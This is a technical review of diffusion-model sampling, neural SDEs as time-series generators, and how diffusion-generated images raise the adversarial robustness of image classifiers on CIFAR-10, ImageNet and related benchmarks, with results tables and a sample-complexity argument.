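Early samplers were slow. Song and colleagues compared several on CIFAR-10, first using the equation that only adds noise. With 1,000 steps, the noisy reverse equation gave an FID of 4.79 and the deterministic one gave 15.41. Doubling the number of steps lowered the deterministic FID only to 10.54, while using the extra 1,000 network evaluations to correct the sample after each step lowered it to 3.51. Each correction moved the sample along the score and added a little noise while holding the noise level fixed. For the equation that also shrinks the image, the two samplers were much closer, with FIDs of 3.21 and 3.59 after 1,000 steps. Their best FID, which also relied on a better network, was 2.20.

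Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, argued that researchers had bundled design choices that could be made separately, such as the noise levels, the solver and the scaling of the network's inputs and outputs. The standard CIFAR-10 sampler for their model, EDM, follows the deterministic equation in 18 steps, which get smaller as the noise level falls. Each step averages two slopes, as in the hand calculation, except the last, which uses one, so an image needs only 35 network evaluations. The FID was 1.97 without class labels and 1.79 with them.

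The changes improved the FID of a network that others had already trained on small ImageNet pictures from 2.07 to 1.55 without retraining, and retraining brought it to 1.36. The saving in computation matters most for augmentation, which can require very large datasets. Generating a million images takes 35 million network evaluations with EDM, compared with two billion for a sampler that uses 2,000 per image.

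### Choosing the class

A new training image needs a label. An unconditional diffusion model generates images without labels, so an existing classifier has to assign pseudo-labels afterwards. A class-conditional model receives the label as an extra input during training. To generate an image of a frog, the program supplies the label "frog" at every step and keeps it as the label of the finished image. This label can be wrong, because the model can generate an image that doesn't look like a frog.

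An unconditional model can also produce a chosen class y, because the score for that class splits into two terms:

$$\nabla_x\log p_t(x\mid y)=\nabla_x\log p_t(x)+\nabla_x\log p_t(y\mid x)$$

The diffusion model supplies the first term. The second term comes from a classifier trained on noisy images and points towards images that look more like class y. Song and colleagues used the two terms together to generate images of chosen classes without retraining the diffusion model.

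Guidance gives the second term a weight w greater than one. The common classifier-free form needs no separate classifier. It uses one network that can estimate the score with or without the label, and exaggerates the difference:

$$s=s_{\text{without}}+w\,(s_{\text{with}}-s_{\text{without}})$$

Suppose that frogs are numbers around 2 and trucks are equally common numbers around −2, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. At noise level 1 and x = 0, the contributions of the two classes cancel out, so the score without a label is 0. With the label "frog", the score is 2/1.25 = 1.6. A guidance weight of 1 leaves it at 1.6, and a weight of 2 doubles it to 3.2. Strong guidance gives images that are more typical of their class but less varied, which is a drawback for augmentation because its purpose is largely to add variety.

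### Neural SDEs as generators

In a diffusion model, only the last point of each path matters, because that is the finished image. Neural SDEs used as generators usually model the path itself, such as a share price over a day. Kidger, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Neural SDEs as Infinite-Dimensional GANs*, wrote their generator as

$$X_0=\zeta_\theta(V),\qquad dX_t=\mu_\theta(t,X_t)\,dt+\sigma_\theta(t,X_t)\,dW_t,\qquad Y_t=\alpha_\theta X_t+\beta_\theta$$

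Neural networks supply the starting state ζ, the drift μ and the noise term σ. V is random noise, so different paths can start in different places. The output Y is a linear readout of a hidden state X, which can carry information about the past. If X itself were the output, the output's future could depend only on its present value.

The learned noise term, σ, suits series whose randomness varies with the state. For example, a market can be more volatile at some price levels than at others, and σ can grow or shrink to match. A neural SDE also suits data recorded at uneven times, because its path has a value at every moment. If a hospital measures one patient at hours 0, 1.5 and 7 and another at hours 0, 3 and 4, a neural SDE models both records as readings from continuous paths, and the solver can compute values at any time needed.

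Matching the distribution at each separate time would not be enough here. A process that draws one random number and holds it forever can have the same distribution at every moment as one that fluctuates constantly, yet their graphs look very different. An image generator can replace its noisy equation with a deterministic one because only the final distribution matters, but the same replacement would not work for a model of share prices, where the whole path matters.

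Ordinary maximum likelihood cannot be used for training because a continuous path has no probability density in the usual sense. Researchers have found two main ways around this.

Latent SDEs, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2020, maximise a lower bound on the likelihood of the observations. As El-Laham and colleagues describe the method, it uses two SDEs for a hidden path Z. The prior has drift f_α and describes paths before the model sees any data. The posterior has drift f_φ and describes the paths that fit a particular observed series. A decoder network turns Z into predicted observations. With readings x at times t₁ to t_K, the bound is

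$$\log p(x)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_\theta(x_{t_k}\mid Z_{t_k})-\tfrac12\int_0^T\Big\|\frac{f_\phi-f_\alpha}{g}\Big\|^2dt\Big]$$

The first term rewards paths that fit the readings. The second penalises differences between the posterior and prior drifts, relative to the noise g, which both SDEs share so that the penalty can be computed. The penalty per unit of time is half the square of the drift difference divided by g. If the drifts are 0.5 and 0.2 and g is 0.1, the ratio is 3 and the penalty is 4.5. If g is 0.3, the ratio is 1 and the penalty is only 0.5, because noisier paths are more likely to differ that much by chance. To generate a new series, the program simulates the prior and decodes the result.

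El-Laham and colleagues object that real data may not fit a prior on the entire hidden path. If the prior is plain Brownian motion, for example, the decoder alone must turn it into realistic data. They instead place a prior only on the starting state. They also note that smooth drift and noise terms model sudden breaks poorly, such as the fall in share prices during the COVID period, so they fit one SDE before each break and another after it.

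Kidger and colleagues took the other route and trained the SDE as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell generated data from real data. Classical modellers fit an SDE by choosing a few statistics in advance, such as option prices, and adjusting the equation until its averages match the data. A discriminator amounts to a statistic that the computer learns. Theirs reads a path Y through another differential equation and turns its final state into a single rating:

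$$dH_t=f_\phi(t,H_t)\,dt+g_\phi(t,H_t)\,dY_t,\qquad D=m_\phi\cdot H_T$$

The discriminator is a neural controlled differential equation (CDE), and changes in the path Y drive it as Brownian motion drives the generator. The discriminator learns to score generated paths higher than real ones, and the generator learns to lower the scores of its paths. The generator has succeeded when no discriminator can distinguish its paths from real ones.

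On share-price data with 14.6 million points, this neural SDE beat two rival models on all three tests. When a forecasting model was trained only on generated data and tested on real prices, its loss was 0.144 with data from the neural SDE, 0.725 with data from a model that transforms Brownian motion directly, and 46.2 with data from a latent differential equation that has no noise term. The neural SDE also gave the best forecasts for air pollution in Beijing, although the Brownian motion model's pollution data was harder for a classifier to distinguish from real data. These forecasting tests are the closest to augmentation because they measure how useful the generated series are as training data.

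### In what sense is a diffusion model a neural SDE?

The reverse equation of a diffusion model is a neural SDE because its drift contains a neural network, but the forward equation contains no network and so is not a neural SDE. This explains why the literature sometimes groups diffusion models with neural SDEs and sometimes contrasts them. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow, 2026) calls score-based diffusion models "a strict special case" of neural SDEs trained to match a distribution at a final time. Kidger and colleagues stress that the SDE of Song and colleagues is fixed in advance except for one term, which a network approximates.

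| | Diffusion model | Latent SDE | SDE trained as a GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| What networks learn | The score within the reverse drift | Drift, noise term and decoder | Starting state, drift, noise term and readout |
| Size of the noise | Fixed in advance | Learned | Learned |
| Training loss | Squared error in removing noise | Bound on the likelihood | Ratings from a discriminator |
| Paths simulated in training | None | Whole paths | Whole paths |
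| What it has to match | Final images | Observed series | Whole paths |
| Typical data | Images | Time series | Time series |

The fixed noise makes diffusion models much easier to train than general neural SDEs. Since the forward equations have simple drifts, the program can compute a training image at any noise level directly from the clean image, as in x₀ + σz, without simulating the equation. Each example is then an ordinary regression problem. In a general neural SDE, the networks determine the path, so the program has to simulate it and then work out how each weight affected the result.

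### Training cost and stability

Krishnamurthy and colleagues compare the time and memory that the available methods need. The simplest method stores every step of the simulation and works backwards through it, so both time and memory grow in proportion to the number of steps. Another reconstructs the path by solving a second equation backwards. Its time still grows with the number of steps, but its memory use does not. Carrying the sensitivities forward with the path also saves memory, but the time then grows with the number of dimensions too, so this method is a poor choice for data as large as images.

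Averaging over random paths adds computation. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of paths, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe Wiener-space cubature, which replaces the random paths with a small set of carefully chosen deterministic ones. Its error can be inversely proportional to the number of paths, so ten times the accuracy takes only ten times as many. This improvement depends on drift and noise terms of a suitable form, and the deterministic paths have to be computed beforehand.

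Adversarial training also causes instability. The discriminator's output must not change too sharply in response to small changes in a path, but the discriminator processes the path step by step, so any excess sensitivity compounds. Magnifying differences by 5% at each step magnifies them nearly 19-fold over 60 steps. Kidger and colleagues found that two standard ways of limiting this failed, so they had to penalise the sensitivity of the discriminator as a whole. The memory-saving method then gave gradients too inaccurate for training, so they stored the steps instead. They also had to cap the rates of change, average the weights over training and use one particular optimiser, whose advantage they could not explain.

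In *HGAN-SDEs*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the computation and instability to the CDE discriminator. They replaced it with a small network built on Hermite functions, a family of wave-like curves that fall towards zero on both sides. A weighted sum of enough of these curves can approximate any ordinary probability density, and three or four were enough in their experiments. On a simulated process, training took 1.2 GPU-hours, compared with 10.0 for the CDE discriminator and 6.5 for an LSTM, an older type of network for sequences. The squared error over the predicted series also fell from 0.11 with the CDE to 0.04.

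The differences were far larger on some other simulated processes. On a mean-reverting one, the error was 0.89 for HGAN-SDEs and 214.54 for the CDE version. Kidger and colleagues had reported excellent agreement on a similar process, but they generated whole series from scratch, while Xu and colleagues predicted the next 50 points from the previous 100. On both stocks, a Transformer matched the overall distribution and its tails more closely than HGAN-SDEs did, so the results don't fully support the claim that HGAN-SDEs did best on every real dataset. The mathematical argument for the discriminator covers only a one-dimensional process, so it can't be used to predict how well the method would work on images.

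An independent comparison is less favourable to neural SDEs in general. In *GenTS*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more than twenty time-series generators and found diffusion models the strongest group overall. On twelve single-variable datasets, neither the latent SDE nor the SDE trained as a GAN ever ranked in the top three on Context-FID, a version of FID that uses features from a network trained on each dataset. On heart recordings, they scored 4.27 and 9.99, while the diffusion model ImagenTime scored 0.03 (lower is better). The comparison did not include HGAN-SDEs, and the series in these tests had only 24 steps, which leaves little room for the main advantage of continuous paths. Wang and colleagues still consider differential equations promising and underexplored for continuous-time data.

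They also measured how much time each kind of model takes to train and to sample from. Neural SDEs are slow to train because they solve equations at every update, while diffusion models are slow to sample from. Slow sampling is acceptable for augmentation because a research group can generate the images once and reuse them for every classifier it trains. Neural SDEs would also have to produce much larger outputs to generate images for augmentation. The paths that Kidger and colleagues generated had at most six dimensions, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values.

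## How much robustness do diffusion-generated images add?

Since 2021, several research groups have added images from diffusion models to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a million such images raise the robust accuracy of a network with 36 million parameters by six to nine percentage points, and better diffusion models give larger gains. The highest published scores also depend on bigger networks and much longer training, so the images account for only part of the improvement.

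### Generate, label, then train against attacks

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, set out the recipe that most later work follows. It needs no data beyond the original training set, which for CIFAR-10 means 50,000 photographs:

1. Train a diffusion model and an ordinary classifier on the photographs.
2. Sample new images from the diffusion model, and label each one with the class that the ordinary classifier predicts.
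3. Train a new classifier adversarially on a mixture of photographs and generated images.

Gowal and colleagues generated images with DDPM, a diffusion model from 2020. DDPM generates images without class labels, so they used an ordinary classifier to label them. An attacker could easily fool this classifier, but that does no harm because it only labels images that nobody has attacked. It does need to be accurate, and it labelled 95.68% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They built a set of 100,000 images for each of the ten classes before training began, because sampling during training would have been slow.

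The new classifier minimises a weighted sum of two adversarial losses:

$$\min_\theta\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),f_{\mathrm{NR}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

D is the set of photographs, D̂ the set of generated images, and f_NR the ordinary, non-robust classifier. The first term is the adversarial training loss of Mądry and colleagues. The second applies the same attack to generated images and uses the pseudo-label f_NR(x) in place of a true label. The mixing factor α weights the two terms, so α = 1 gives ordinary adversarial training and α = 0 trains the classifier only on generated images. In the experiments, Gowal and colleagues used the TRADES loss with ten PGD steps and averaged the network's weights over training.

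In practice, α is the share of photographs in each batch. With α = 0.3, a typical value, a batch of 1,024 contains 307 photographs and 717 generated images. If the program pooled 50,000 photographs with a million generated images and drew at random, a batch would contain about 49 photographs.

The mixture also changes how often the classifier trains on each image. An epoch is still 50,000 images, however many are available, so the training time stays the same and 400 epochs amount to 20 million draws. Without generated data, each photograph is drawn 400 times. With α = 0.3, each photograph is drawn 120 times and each of the million generated images 14 times, so the network has much less opportunity to memorise any of them.

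The best α depends on the generator. A higher α makes the training data more realistic on average, but includes fewer images that differ from the photographs. Gowal and colleagues found that training on the million DDPM-generated images alone gave more robustness than training on the 50,000 photographs alone.

Generated images are not a substitute for adversarial training. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) found that networks trained on synthetic images were significantly more vulnerable to adversarial examples than networks trained on real ones. The difference was largest for networks trained with class labels. The study replaced real images with synthetic ones instead of mixing the two, so it doesn't test data augmentation directly, but it gives no reason to expect generated images to add robustness without adversarial training.

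### Results with and without generated images

Most of the CIFAR-10 experiments use one of two wide residual networks. WRN-28-10 has 28 layers and 36 million weights, and WRN-70-16 has 70 layers and 267 million. The table shows the robust accuracy that Gowal and colleagues reported. The networks in the "with" column trained on a million DDPM images, except for the ImageNet network, which trained on five million.

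| Dataset and budget | Network | Without | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 60.73% | 6.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 63.58% | 6.44 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | WRN-70-16 | 74.50% | 78.31% | 3.81 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 30.03% | 33.49% | 3.46 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | 56.83% | 60.90% | 4.07 |
| TinyImageNet, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | 21.56% | 26.66% | 5.10 |
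| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ResNet-152 | 44.44% | 45.30% | 0.86 |

The first row is the most reliable. Its baseline is the average of ten networks with a spread of 0.39 points, so the gain of 6.29 points is too large to be due to chance. The baselines for WRN-70-16 come from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers and are less closely matched.

The gain depended heavily on the generator. With the best α for each, images from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network, raised the first row's baseline by 3.73 points, although their FID of 2.57 was better than DDPM's 3.15. Two other generators added between one and two points. Even blurry random samples from a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class added 0.93 points.

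For TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet at a resolution of 64 × 64, Gowal and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on all of ImageNet. The generated images therefore carried information from photographs outside the classifier's training set. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, later tested a newer diffusion model trained on each dataset. A million images from the generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. With the generator trained on ImageNet, the same network reached 31.30%. The proportion of real images differed between the two runs, but most of the benefit on this dataset evidently came from the extra photographs used to train the generator.

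On ImageNet, the generated images added less than a point of robust accuracy and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.78% compared with 68.74% without them. ImageNet already has more than a million photographs, so adding more images may help less. Its pictures are also much larger and more varied, which makes them harder for a diffusion model to imitate.

Gowal and colleagues got their best results with 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs of training. WRN-28-10 reached 63.38% robust accuracy and WRN-70-16 reached 66.10%, each about two and a half points higher than with a million images and 400 epochs. The 2,000 epochs draw 100 million training images in total, including some photographs, so the classifier sees each generated image less than once on average. The number of images and the length of training changed together, so these runs do not show which mattered. A ResNet-18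 trained this way reached 58.50%, compared with 50.64% without generated images, which was higher than a WRN-70-16 trained only on photographs.

Rebuffi and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, also tested generated images in the first version of their work on CutMix. They trained the two wide networks for 800 epochs with a million DDPM images and got 60.73% and 64.20% robust accuracy, which is 3.23 and 4.13 points higher than with CutMix alone. These gains are smaller than those in the table because CutMix had already raised the baseline. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) describes an independent version of the recipe that puts equal numbers of real and generated images in each batch and takes twice as long to train as the baseline. With ten million DDPM images, a 34-layer wide network reached 60.27% robust accuracy.

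Real photographs still added more robustness per image than generated ones. Rebuffi and colleagues brought WRN-28-10 to 63.05% with half a million extra photographs, about what Gowal and colleagues achieved with 100 million generated images and longer training. Gowal and colleagues wrote that their best network beat every RobustBench entry trained on extra photographs, but the leaderboard now includes such an entry by Rebuffi and colleagues that scores slightly higher, at 66.56%.

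### A better diffusion model

Wang and colleagues asked whether progress in diffusion models since DDPM would make classifiers more robust. They replaced DDPM with EDM, a faster model by Karras and colleagues, and kept most of Rebuffi and colleagues' training procedure. Later papers call this method DM-AT, for diffusion models with adversarial training.

DM-AT also labels the images differently, giving each one the class requested from its class-conditional EDM model. For the smallest generated CIFAR datasets, Wang and colleagues generated five million images, scored them with an ordinary classifier, and kept the top-scoring 20% in each class. They kept every image for larger datasets. Photographs make up 30% of each batch when there are a million generated images and 20% when there are more.

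The best DM-AT networks are all WRN-70-16 models trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images. The table compares them with the best earlier networks of the same design that used no extra photographs. All scores are from AutoAttack.

| Dataset and budget | Earlier best | DM-AT | DM-AT clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.11% | 70.69% | 93.25% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 80.42% | 84.86% | 95.54% |
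| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 34.64% | 42.67% | 75.22% |

The CIFAR-10 network was the first trained without extra photographs to exceed 90% clean accuracy and 70% robust accuracy. All three networks also beat the best RobustBench entries of the time that used extra photographs.

Better images account for some of the improvement over earlier work, but closely matched comparisons suggest that their share varies by dataset. An earlier method by Pang and colleagues used a million DDPM images. With the same number of images, network, batch size and 400 epochs of training, DM-AT scored 65.54% on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.74% for the earlier method. The difference was larger on CIFAR-100, at 38.69% compared with 33.65%. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the new generator may not explain all of the improvement.

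Gains in robust accuracy don't closely follow improvements in FID. EDM lowered the FID from 5.58 to 2.09 on CIFAR-100 and, by a larger proportion, from 4.89 to 1.39 on SVHN. Yet on SVHN, robust accuracy with a million images rose only from Rebuffi and colleagues' 61.09% to 61.85%.

Wang and colleagues also varied image quality directly by changing the number of sampling steps. They trained WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 with a million images each time:

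| Sampling steps | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% |

Very poor images lowered robust accuracy by more than five points, although they still gave better results than no generated images. From 10 steps onwards the differences were small. Robust accuracy varied by 0.12 points across five repeated runs with 20 steps, so the difference of a third of a point between 20 and 40 steps is near the limit of what the experiment can detect. Class-conditional images did better than unconditional ones at every number of steps. At 20 steps the unconditional images gave 62.45%, which is 0.9 points lower, but the two kinds of images were also labelled by different procedures.

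### Separating the data from the network and the training time

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises by about 16 points, from 54.37% for a WRN-28-10 trained without generated images to 70.69% for the record WRN-70-16. We can roughly divide this gain using the experiments of Wang and colleagues. Each row of the table compares two networks that differ in one respect.

| Change | Held fixed | Before | After | Gain |
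|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one million generated images | WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | 54.37% | 63.35% | 8.98 |
| Use 50 million images instead of one million | WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | 63.35% | 64.53% | 1.18 |
| Train for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 | WRN-28-10, 20 million images | 63.69% | 67.31% | 3.62 |
| Use WRN-70-16 instead of WRN-28-10 | One million images, 400 epochs | 63.35% | 65.54% | 2.19 |

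The first million images therefore account for a little over half of the total gain. Training six times as long adds more than multiplying the number of images by 50, and the larger network adds about two points. With five million generated images, raising the batch size from 128 to 2,048 also improved robust accuracy from 63.90% to 65.50%. The best DM-AT networks used batches of 1,024 or 2,048.

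These gains depend on one another, so adding them up would be misleading. Longer training helps only when there are enough generated images. Without any, doubling training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%. With 20 million, the same change raised it from 63.69% to 65.66%. Accuracy kept rising up to 2,400 epochs, though the last 800 added only 0.17 points. Part of the gain in the third row is therefore also due to the generated images.

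Training time also matters when judging the 2021 results. According to Wang and colleagues, the SVHN and TinyImageNet networks that used generated images trained for 800 epochs, while their baselines trained for 400. On CIFAR-10, doubling both the training time and the batch size for DM-AT with a million images raised robust accuracy by only 0.61 points. The longer training therefore probably accounts for a small part of the 4.07-point gain on SVHN.

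Generated images also improve clean accuracy, from 84.55% to about 91.1% in the experiment in the first row. Most ways of making a classifier more robust lower clean accuracy, as happened when Zhang and colleagues increased the weight on stability in TRADES. With a million generated images, that weight has little effect. Raising it from 2 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 1.03 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.34, and raising it further lowered both.

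### The end of robust overfitting

Wang and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with different numbers of generated images to find out how many are enough. They recorded each network's robust accuracy at its best checkpoint and at the end of training.

| Generated images | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
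| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 10 million | 64.19% | 64.28% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, the network loses nine points between its best version and the end of training, which is the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues described. With 200,000 generated images, the drop shrinks to less than a point, and with 500,000 it disappears. The best version also comes later, at epoch 395 with 500,000 generated images compared with epoch 91 without any, so early stopping no longer makes much difference.

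This seems to happen because generated images keep the network from fitting its training set so closely. Without them, the training loss approaches zero in the last few epochs. As Wang and colleagues added generated images, training accuracy fell while test accuracy rose.

Beyond 500,000 images the gains are small, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the network's limited capacity. A simpler reason at the top of the range is that a 400-epoch run draws only 14 to 16 million generated images, so a network with 50 million available is never trained on most of them. The experiment therefore cannot show how much 50 million images would help a network trained long enough to use them all. Returns up to about ten million are limited, though, since going from one million to ten million added less than a point.

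Classical augmentation beyond flips and crops no longer helped when WRN-28-10 was trained with a million EDM images. Flips and crops alone gave a robust accuracy of 63.35%. Adding Cutout gave 63.30%, and IDBH, the scheme that Li and Spratling designed for adversarial training, gave 63.24%. RandAugment, AutoAugment and CutMix did slightly worse still, with CutMix the lowest at 62.81%. CutMix and IDBH had both improved on flips and crops in networks trained without generated data. They probably stopped helping because such edits work mainly by reducing robust overfitting, which the generated images had already removed.

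### Attacks under a different norm

The gains carry over only partly to attacks not used in training. Huang and colleagues took networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255 and also tested them against ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5. A 34-layer wide network adversarially trained without generated images scored 55.27% under ℓ∞ and 62.28% under ℓ2. A WRN-28-10 trained with DM-AT on 20 million generated images for 2,400 epochs scored 67.31% and 70.25%, an advantage of about 12 points under ℓ∞ but only about 8 under ℓ2.

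The record WRN-70-16, trained with 50 million generated images, was more than three percentage points better than that smaller network under ℓ∞ but slightly worse under ℓ2, where it scored 69.78%. A WRN-70-16 that Wang and colleagues trained for the ℓ2 budget scored 84.86%, so generated images do not remove the need to train against the kind of attack the classifier must resist.

### ImageNet with newer models

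Huang and colleagues have since found much larger gains on ImageNet than the 0.86 points that Gowal and colleagues reported, which had suggested that generated images might be useful only for small pictures. They started from DINOv3 networks, which had already learned general visual features from other, unlabeled images, and trained them adversarially on ImageNet for 100 epochs. For some networks, they added four million images generated by LightningDiT, a recent diffusion model. They trained each network three times, and the table gives the averages at 4/255.

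| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.91% | 49.40% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40% | 54.34% |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 73.75% | 51.62% |
| ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67% | 54.88% |

Robust accuracy rose by 4.94 points for ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, and by 3.26 points for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides the picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. It varied by less than half a point between runs. Both networks in each pair started from the same pretrained weights, so pretraining cannot explain the difference within a pair. But pretraining does raise the absolute scores, which makes them hard to compare with the 45.30% of Gowal and colleagues, who also used an older network design. No experiment shows whether the larger gain comes from the better generator, the pretrained networks or the training procedure.

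Under ℓ2 attacks of size 2.0, which neither network was trained against, generated images raised the accuracy of ConvNeXt-B from 40.01% to 43.54% but lowered that of ViT-B/16 from 53.26% to 50.75%. The three runs of ViT-B/16 with generated images varied by about a point, so the drop is probably real, though less certain than the gains at 4/255.

In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) claim a much higher ImageNet score of 71.54% under AutoAttack. They credit both synthetic data and larger models, and say earlier attempts with synthetic data brought limited improvements. They also found that the training loss oscillated at this scale, causing overfitting that they had to counteract.

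That score doesn't measure how much robustness generated images add, because the abstract gives no result for the same network without them. It also omits the perturbation budget, network, pretraining and number of images. The budget alone could make a large difference. The ViT-B/16 that Huang and colleagues trained with generated images scores 54.88% at 4/255 but 65.65% at 2/255.

A larger model and more web data can also produce a score in this range. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% under ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet for a billion-weight network trained on more than a billion web images. Until someone compares Wu and colleagues' model with an otherwise identical one trained without synthetic images, Huang and colleagues' figures are better evidence for the effect of synthetic images.

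### Which leading models use generated data?

In early April 2026, the top ten RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 all used generated images to train either the model itself or a network it builds on. The table shows the top five, ranked by their lowest accuracy under any known attack.

| Rank | Entry | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
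| 2 | MeanSparse, added to the network above | 300 million | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| 3 | Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-82-8 | 300 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| 4 | *Robust Principles*, a modified WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 5 | Wang and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The second entry uses MeanSparse, which modifies the internal features of a trained network. Bunzel gave its score of 75.28%, measured with the standard AutoAttack, as the highest on the leaderboard. An attack that uses an approximate gradient for the added operation lowered the score to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network. Bartoldson and colleagues followed the DM-AT training procedure, so all five entries in the table are closely related or directly extend the same approach.

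The best entry that used extra photographs instead of generated images ranks eleventh, at 66.56%. The best entry that used neither scores 58.09%. The data doesn't account for all of these gaps, because the leading networks are also among the largest and trained the longest. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) presents evidence that the scores may be inflated because the generated images closely resemble the test images.

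The leaderboard omits some strong results. Huang and colleagues list a vision transformer trained with DM-AT and 50 million generated images that scores 71.31%, higher than the WRN-70-16 trained with the same number of images. They raised this to 72.03% by also using the diffusion model's internal features during training.

On CIFAR-100, the DM-AT network of Wang and colleagues still led RobustBench in early April 2026, three years after its publication. It scored 42.66%, after a later attack broke 0.01% of the test images that AutoAttack had not broken. The top six entries all used generated images, either directly or through the network they built on. The best entry that used extra photographs instead scored 36.88%, and the best that used neither scored 32.52%.

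## Why would images made from the same training set help?

Adding a million images from a diffusion model to a classifier's training set raises robust accuracy by six to nine points, even when the diffusion model was trained only on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs as the classifier. Each generated image depends only on those photographs, the diffusion model's design and random numbers, so the images hold no information about frogs or trucks beyond what the photographs and the design supplied.

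Most explanations start from a theoretical result about how many examples a robust classifier needs. That result explains the benefit of new photographs well, but it explains much less of the benefit of generated images.

### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed two classes of points in d dimensions. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

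$$x=y\,\theta^*+\sigma z$$

Here z is standard normal noise and θ* is the mean of the positive class. The length of θ* is √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The noise level σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). At that level the classes overlap heavily in any single coordinate, but a classifier that combines all the coordinates can still separate them.

One labelled example is enough to learn a linear classifier that gets at most 1% of new points wrong, with high probability. Robust learning takes more. If an attacker can move every coordinate by ε, the number of examples n that a classifier needs satisfies

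$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\ \le\ n\ \le\ c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

where c and c′ are constants that do not depend on d. For a fixed ε, the requirement therefore grows like √d, up to a logarithm. The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm, however clever.

For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. This does not mean that CIFAR-10 needs 55 times as many photographs, because the theory does not specify the constant factors and assumes data drawn from two Gaussian distributions, which do not describe photographs.

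A numerical example shows where the extra requirement comes from. Suppose d is 3,072, every coordinate has mean 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, and σ is 5. The classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds the results. If the weights are the coordinates of one positive example, new positive points score about 3,072 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1,400, so only about 2% score below zero and get the wrong label.

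An attacker with ε = 0.25 moves each coordinate against its weight, which lowers the score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This makes the errors in the weights add up, whereas on ordinary inputs they largely cancel out. Weights taken from one example are mostly noise and have an average absolute value of about 4.1, so the score falls by about 3,100 and the classifier gets roughly half the points wrong. Averaging 25 examples cuts the noise in the weights from 5 to 1 and their average absolute value to about 1.2. The attack then lowers the score by only about 900, the score's standard deviation is about 400, and the classifier makes almost no errors.

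Schmidt and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Their adversarially trained network fully fitted the attacked training images but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. They suggested that the dataset may be too small.

The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the data and the classifier. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values does not, because a small attack cannot change the rounded value. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding such a rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed to be robust.

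### Extra inputs matter more than extra labels

The stability term in TRADES needs no labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) uses this property to replace labelled examples with unlabelled ones. An ordinary classifier assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabelled inputs before robust training begins. Gowal and colleagues later applied this method to generated images.

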